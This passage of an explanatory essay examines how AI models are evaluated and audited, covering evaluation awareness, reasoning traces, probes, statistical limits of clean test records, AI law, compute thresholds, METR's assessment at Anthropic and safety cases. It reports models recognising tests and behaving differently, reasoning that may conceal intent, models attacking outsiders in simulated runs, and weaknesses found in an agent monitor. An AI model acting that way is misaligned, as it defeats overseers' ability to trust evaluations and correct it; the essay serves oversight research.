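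### What written reasoning adds

Most leading models now write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning can reveal why a model did something, as it did for GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5, or that a model suspects it is being tested. Like other behaviour, evaluators can read it easily and without access to the model's internal states.

A model's written reasoning is much better evidence when it contains something incriminating than when it doesn't. If a model plans a deception in writing and then carries it out, the reasoning explains its behaviour fairly clearly. But reasoning that looks innocent may leave something out. Li and colleagues report that models without a written reasoning stage mention tests in under 1% of runs, yet do not obviously behave as if they were unaware of being tested. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that language models' explanations of their decisions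 often do not match how they reached them.

Training can make written reasoning less trustworthy. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing its behaviour. Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let the software that assigns rewards see Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. An outsider who read only the transcripts would not have known to account for this error, which may or may not have made the reasoning misleading.

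### What internal states add

Interpretability researchers look inside a model for information that its answers may not reveal. They commonly use a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's activations. To study test awareness, researchers record the activations while the model reads prompts from tests and from real use, then train the probe to tell them apart. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) did this with six models, and in every one the best probe scored above 0.7, where guessing would score 0.5. The models' activations therefore carried some information about which prompts came from tests, whether or not the models mentioned it.

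However, a probe may detect something else that differs between the prompts, such as their style. Even if it detects the right thing, the model may not use that information. Researchers can check this by steering, which means changing the activations directly and watching what the model does. Li and colleagues cite several studies, including Anthropic's system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in which suppressing or altering internal signals of test awareness changed behaviour relevant to safety. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone because it shows that the signals affected what the models did, which an evaluator could not have learned by counting how often the models mentioned tests.

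Internal evidence might also support a claim that something is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model tailors its answers to a user's politics. Asking the model questions can reveal tailoring but can't rule it out. If no classifier could predict from the model's activations whether the user had revealed conservative or liberal views, the auditor would have much better evidence that the model doesn't tailor its answers. But one classifier's failure doesn't show that every classifier would fail. As with elicitation, the auditor has to show that the search was thorough.

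Different methods of detecting evaluation awareness do not always measure the same thing. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models and concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless researchers specify which kind of awareness they measured. A model might have a detectable internal signal that it is being tested, yet never mention tests and behave the same whether or not it is being tested. Simply calling it "aware" or "unaware" would not show whether its behaviour changes, which matters most for interpreting its results.

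### How much access should auditors have?

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that outside auditors who can only query a model can't audit it rigorously. Auditors with white-box access can use the model's internal calculations to search for inputs that make it fail, which is often far more efficient than trial and error. They can also train the model further to look for hidden abilities, and study its parts separately. For example, an auditor who sees only the final output may not know whether the model itself declined a request or a separate filter blocked it.

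Casper and colleagues also want "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the developer built and tested the system. Auditors can use training data to detect contamination, and records of internal tests to decide where to look next. This access also makes it harder for a developer to fix only the answers it expects auditors to check and leave the underlying fault in place.

The strongest reply is that the internal methods are immature. Casper and colleagues themselves call them imperfect and say that nobody yet knows how to extend a thorough analysis of small networks on simple tasks to large models. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system, and describes the results as "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice.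 That guarantee fails for a model that recognises tests and acts differently in them. But probes offer no guarantee either, and researchers can learn whether an internal signal matters only by checking whether it predicts or changes behaviour. The case for more access therefore supports adding to behavioural tests, not replacing them with probes.

Developers also object that wider access could leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses through an interface that never releases the weights, or having them work at the developer's offices, as nuclear inspectors work on site. Some useful evidence does not require the weights. While assembling records to share with METR, Anthropic found the transcripts that its first scan had missed.

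## Can test results certify that a system is safe to use?

Wider access gives auditors more evidence about a model, but they also need a standard for judging the model. In engineering, people set the standard before the examination starts by deciding what the product is for, how often it may fail and who will examine it. An airliner, for example, has limits on its weight, altitude and the weather it may fly in. American and European regulators expect each kind of failure that would destroy the aircraft to happen less than about once per billion flight hours, and they decide whether the maker's evidence is good enough.

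An AI system can pass this kind of examination if its use is narrow. IDx-DR looks for eye disease caused by diabetes in photographs of the retina. Before its main trial, its developers and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set pass marks of detecting 85% of patients with more than mild disease and clearing 82.5% of the others. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that IDx-DR detected 87.2% and cleared 90.7% at ten clinics. The margin of error on the detection rate extends down to about 82%, below the pass mark, so even this result was not conclusive. The FDA allowed its sale for use in adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with the eye disease.

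A general-purpose language model has no comparable list of uses. Its developer usually chooses the tests, decides how much risk to accept and judges the results.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that a system fails in a share *p* of its uses. If an evaluator runs *n* independent trials, the chance that all of them succeed is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

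$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 clean trials the bound is 1%, or 10,000 failures a day at a million uses a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the trials cannot show that. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three million clean trials. A single failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so a 1% bound then requires roughly 470 trials instead of 300.

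*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how much test driving it would take to show that self-driving cars are as safe as human drivers. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that the death rate for driverless cars is no higher, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. To show that an aircraft has no more than one failure in a billion flight hours, the same calculation requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Aviation regulators therefore rely heavily on analysis of the design and on backup systems, as well as on test flights.

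The formula also assumes independent trials. Claude Opus 5.5 attacked no outsiders in UK AISI's 300 simulated runs, which gives a bound of 1% if the runs were independent. However, the runs used only 100 scenarios. If the model does the same thing every time it is given a particular scenario, the repeats add no information and the bound is 3%.

The bound is weaker still if real use differs from the test. Suppose the test left out a kind of request that makes up 5% of real use. The model might fail on all such requests, so the 1% bound from 300 clean trials would rise to 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%. Attackers make this worse because they search for requests that the test omitted. The bound also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use, which may not be true if it can detect tests.

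Strictly, the bound applies only to the exact system tested. If the developer retrains the model, rewrites its instructions or gives it new tools, the count of trials restarts from zero. A small change probably leaves most of a model's behaviour as it was, but the formula doesn't account for that, and larger changes can alter behaviour a great deal. In UK AISI's scenarios, for example, GPT-5.5 never attacked an outsider, but OpenAI's two later models did.

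### What the law requires

No current law on general-purpose models requires developers to prove a failure rate. The EU's AI Act goes furthest in requiring tests. Article 51 classes a model with high-impact capabilities as a "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations has such capabilities. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it by standardised, up-to-date methods and to document attempts to make it misbehave.

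The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. They define levels of risk in advance, say which they would accept, and normally bring in independent evaluators. This resembles engineering practice, except that each company proposes how much risk is acceptable.

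American states mostly require disclosure. The New York details below come from *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), and the Illinois details come from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

| Law | Takes effect | Tests | Disclosure | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | August 2025 | Required, including adversarial testing | Serious incidents, to the authorities | Not annual, but the European Commission can evaluate models itself |
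| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Developer chooses | Safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, incidents within 15 days | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Developer chooses | Safety framework, incidents within 72 hours | Not required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Developer chooses | Similar to California | Annual and independent, from 2028 |

Disclosure lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with its promises, but a developer could comply fully and still release a dangerous model. The value of the Illinois audits will depend on the standard auditors use. If they measure each company only against its own framework, the audit will be easy to pass for a company with a lax one.

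Voluntary guidance describes some of the testing method. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, recommends that organisations document their test data and metrics, record how far the results apply beyond the test conditions, and use assessors who did not build the system. A NIST draft of January 2026, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. Neither document sets a pass mark. A company can be certified under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, but the certificate covers how the company manages its AI work, not how safely a particular model behaves.

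### Why training compute is a poor substitute

California's law applies to models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, ten times the EU's figure. Lawmakers like such thresholds because a developer can calculate the number of operations before training starts, when there is no model to test. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens needs roughly 6 × (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's.

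However, developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computation. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that were among the most capable in the world. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, not only more computing power, according to ITHome's Chinese news report *Anthropic Says Most Claude Models This Year Trained on Under 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026). Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms make training about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a capability level that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to reach today will take 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> in a year and will fall below the EU's threshold after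 about 15 months.

ITHome also reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> since June. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum user worries that the disclosure undermines proposals for international agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters. Another user replies that "most" Claude models need not include the largest, Mythos and Fable.

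Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested a different measure in November. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so a lower figure is better. Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits on loss and other measurements, and not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, mainly because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. oaoage's *Research from Anthropic* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives these figures for OpenAI's models, with capability measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

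| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Going by loss alone, GPT-4.5 should be the strongest of the four, but it is 12 points behind o3. Developers can also shift the figure by changing the training set-up or evaluation format. A limit on loss might push them towards more reinforcement learning, which oaoage reports could be the more dangerous route. SB 53 avoids the main omission by counting operations used in reinforcement learning, but it still ignores how efficiently a developer uses them.

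Anthropic wants companies to track several things together: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

No benchmark can measure how much a model speeds up the company that built it. METR tried to estimate this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves.

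METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the speed-up factor were near 1.3 or 3. The estimate on the capability index was 1.9 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1, almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

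METR also guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. It was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though much of its evidence came from tasks with clear answers.

Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR could list the kinds of evidence that were missing, such as estimates of algorithmic progress, and it acknowledges that much of the material had several plausible interpretations. A second team with the same files might therefore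 have reached a different figure. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. Yet this is one of three things that Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to report publicly.

The exact size of the speedup in Anthropic's research matters because one threshold in the company's safety policy applies when progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated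 1.97 from one of the report's indicators.

By November, Anthropic was warning investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, thinks the company has already crossed the threshold. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to settle the question. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

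### Are the auditors independent?

Before METR's results came out, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only as much authority over the company as the company allows. METR had already disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

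METR's conduct supports both sides of this argument. It takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, although Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that it accepts free access and tokens. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions, but it criticised them anyway and contradicted Anthropic on the early warning threshold.

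Official certification does not guarantee independence either. The US aviation regulator had delegated much of the examination of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Government examiners do at least have powers that investigators a company has invited in lack. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation but supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company, which could give lawmakers the missing evidence.

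Anthropic argues that some information has to stay private because it could help criminals or competitors. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it says that evaluators with access similar to an employee's can publish reasoned conclusions without releasing everything. One of its conditions for independence is that evaluators hold no shares in the company. That would exclude the most obvious conflict of interest, but it does not address Gyges's point about authority.

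Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature. Accountants audit a company against agreed accounting rules, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might escape human control. Cotra argues that outside researchers need to see the evidence to develop a standard. If Cotra is right, redactions slow down the science as well as weakening the particular assessment.

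### Do capability tests still offer assurance?

A low score on a sound test that elicits a model's abilities well can be good evidence that the model is too weak to do a particular kind of harm. As models pass more of these tests, developers have to rely on other evidence, some of it poor. METR (2026) judged in May that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also objected that the report's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

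Staff may not know how much a model helps them. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Those tools are long out of date, but the programmers' mistake is a reason to distrust surveys. A survey can also miss an important warning, depending on the threshold the developer chooses. If the developer rules out a danger whenever most of its staff think the model is incapable of it, a quarter of them could disagree without changing the verdict.

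In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model but wrote that the process behind the decision "is breaking down". On this view, a developer can make several correct release decisions without having a method that will detect the first dangerous model.

Developers reply that capability tests were never meant to establish safety on their own. In the company safety frameworks that the Frontier Model Forum describes, a developer specifies in advance which capabilities would be intolerable without safeguards. If it cannot show that a model lacks them, it adds safeguards, and some frameworks then require a second assessment of the remaining risk. This is a reasonable use of capability tests, but the safety claim for a highly capable model then depends mostly on how well the safeguards work.

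### Safety cases

Engineers bring such evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four arguments that a developer of advanced AI could make:

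- Inability: the system cannot cause a catastrophe.
- Control: safeguards would stop it even if it tried.
- Trustworthiness: it would not try, although it could.
- Deference: AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge it to be safe.

Capability tests support the argument from inability, while propensity tests support the argument from trustworthiness. Setting out both arguments together shows which claim the conclusion depends on. If a model can help someone make a weapon, for example, the argument from inability fails. Excellent results on an honesty test do not replace it, and the developer has to show that its filters and monitoring work.

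Combining safeguards can also reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose a filter and a monitor each stop 300 dangerous requests out of 300, so that each might miss up to 1%. If their mistakes are independent, at most one request in 10,000 gets past both. Showing this by testing the two together would take 30,000 clean trials. Testing them separately gives somewhat less confidence, about 90% that both bounds hold, and the result depends heavily on independence. If the wording that gets past the filter also gets past the monitor, as many as one request in 100 could get through. Testers therefore need to try the monitor on the requests the filter is most likely to miss.

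Anthropic's risk reports are an early form of this approach. In 2025 the company argued in a report that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, and it shared drafts with outside reviewers, as METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August 2026 edition sets out, for each type of risk, the models' capabilities, their behaviour, the safeguards and the resulting level of risk. That edition covered events only up to 15 July, a long delay at the present pace of AI development.

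The main objection to safety cases is that the people who write them usually want to conclude that the system is safe. A British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, although it had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people preparing the case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as a box-ticking exercise. An outside reviewer whose job is to find the weakest step in the argument offers some protection against this, if the reviewer can see the evidence.

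Reviewers also have to test the safeguards. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks examining the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found weaknesses in it. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this.

Monitoring after release covers a very large number of real cases, which tests before release cannot do. A failure too rare to appear in 300 trials may happen many times on the first day of use. If the monitor detects it, the developer can correct or withdraw the model. This works for mistakes that people can put right afterwards, but if a failure could kill many people the first time it happens, the developer has to make the case that the system is safe before release, with far fewer trials.
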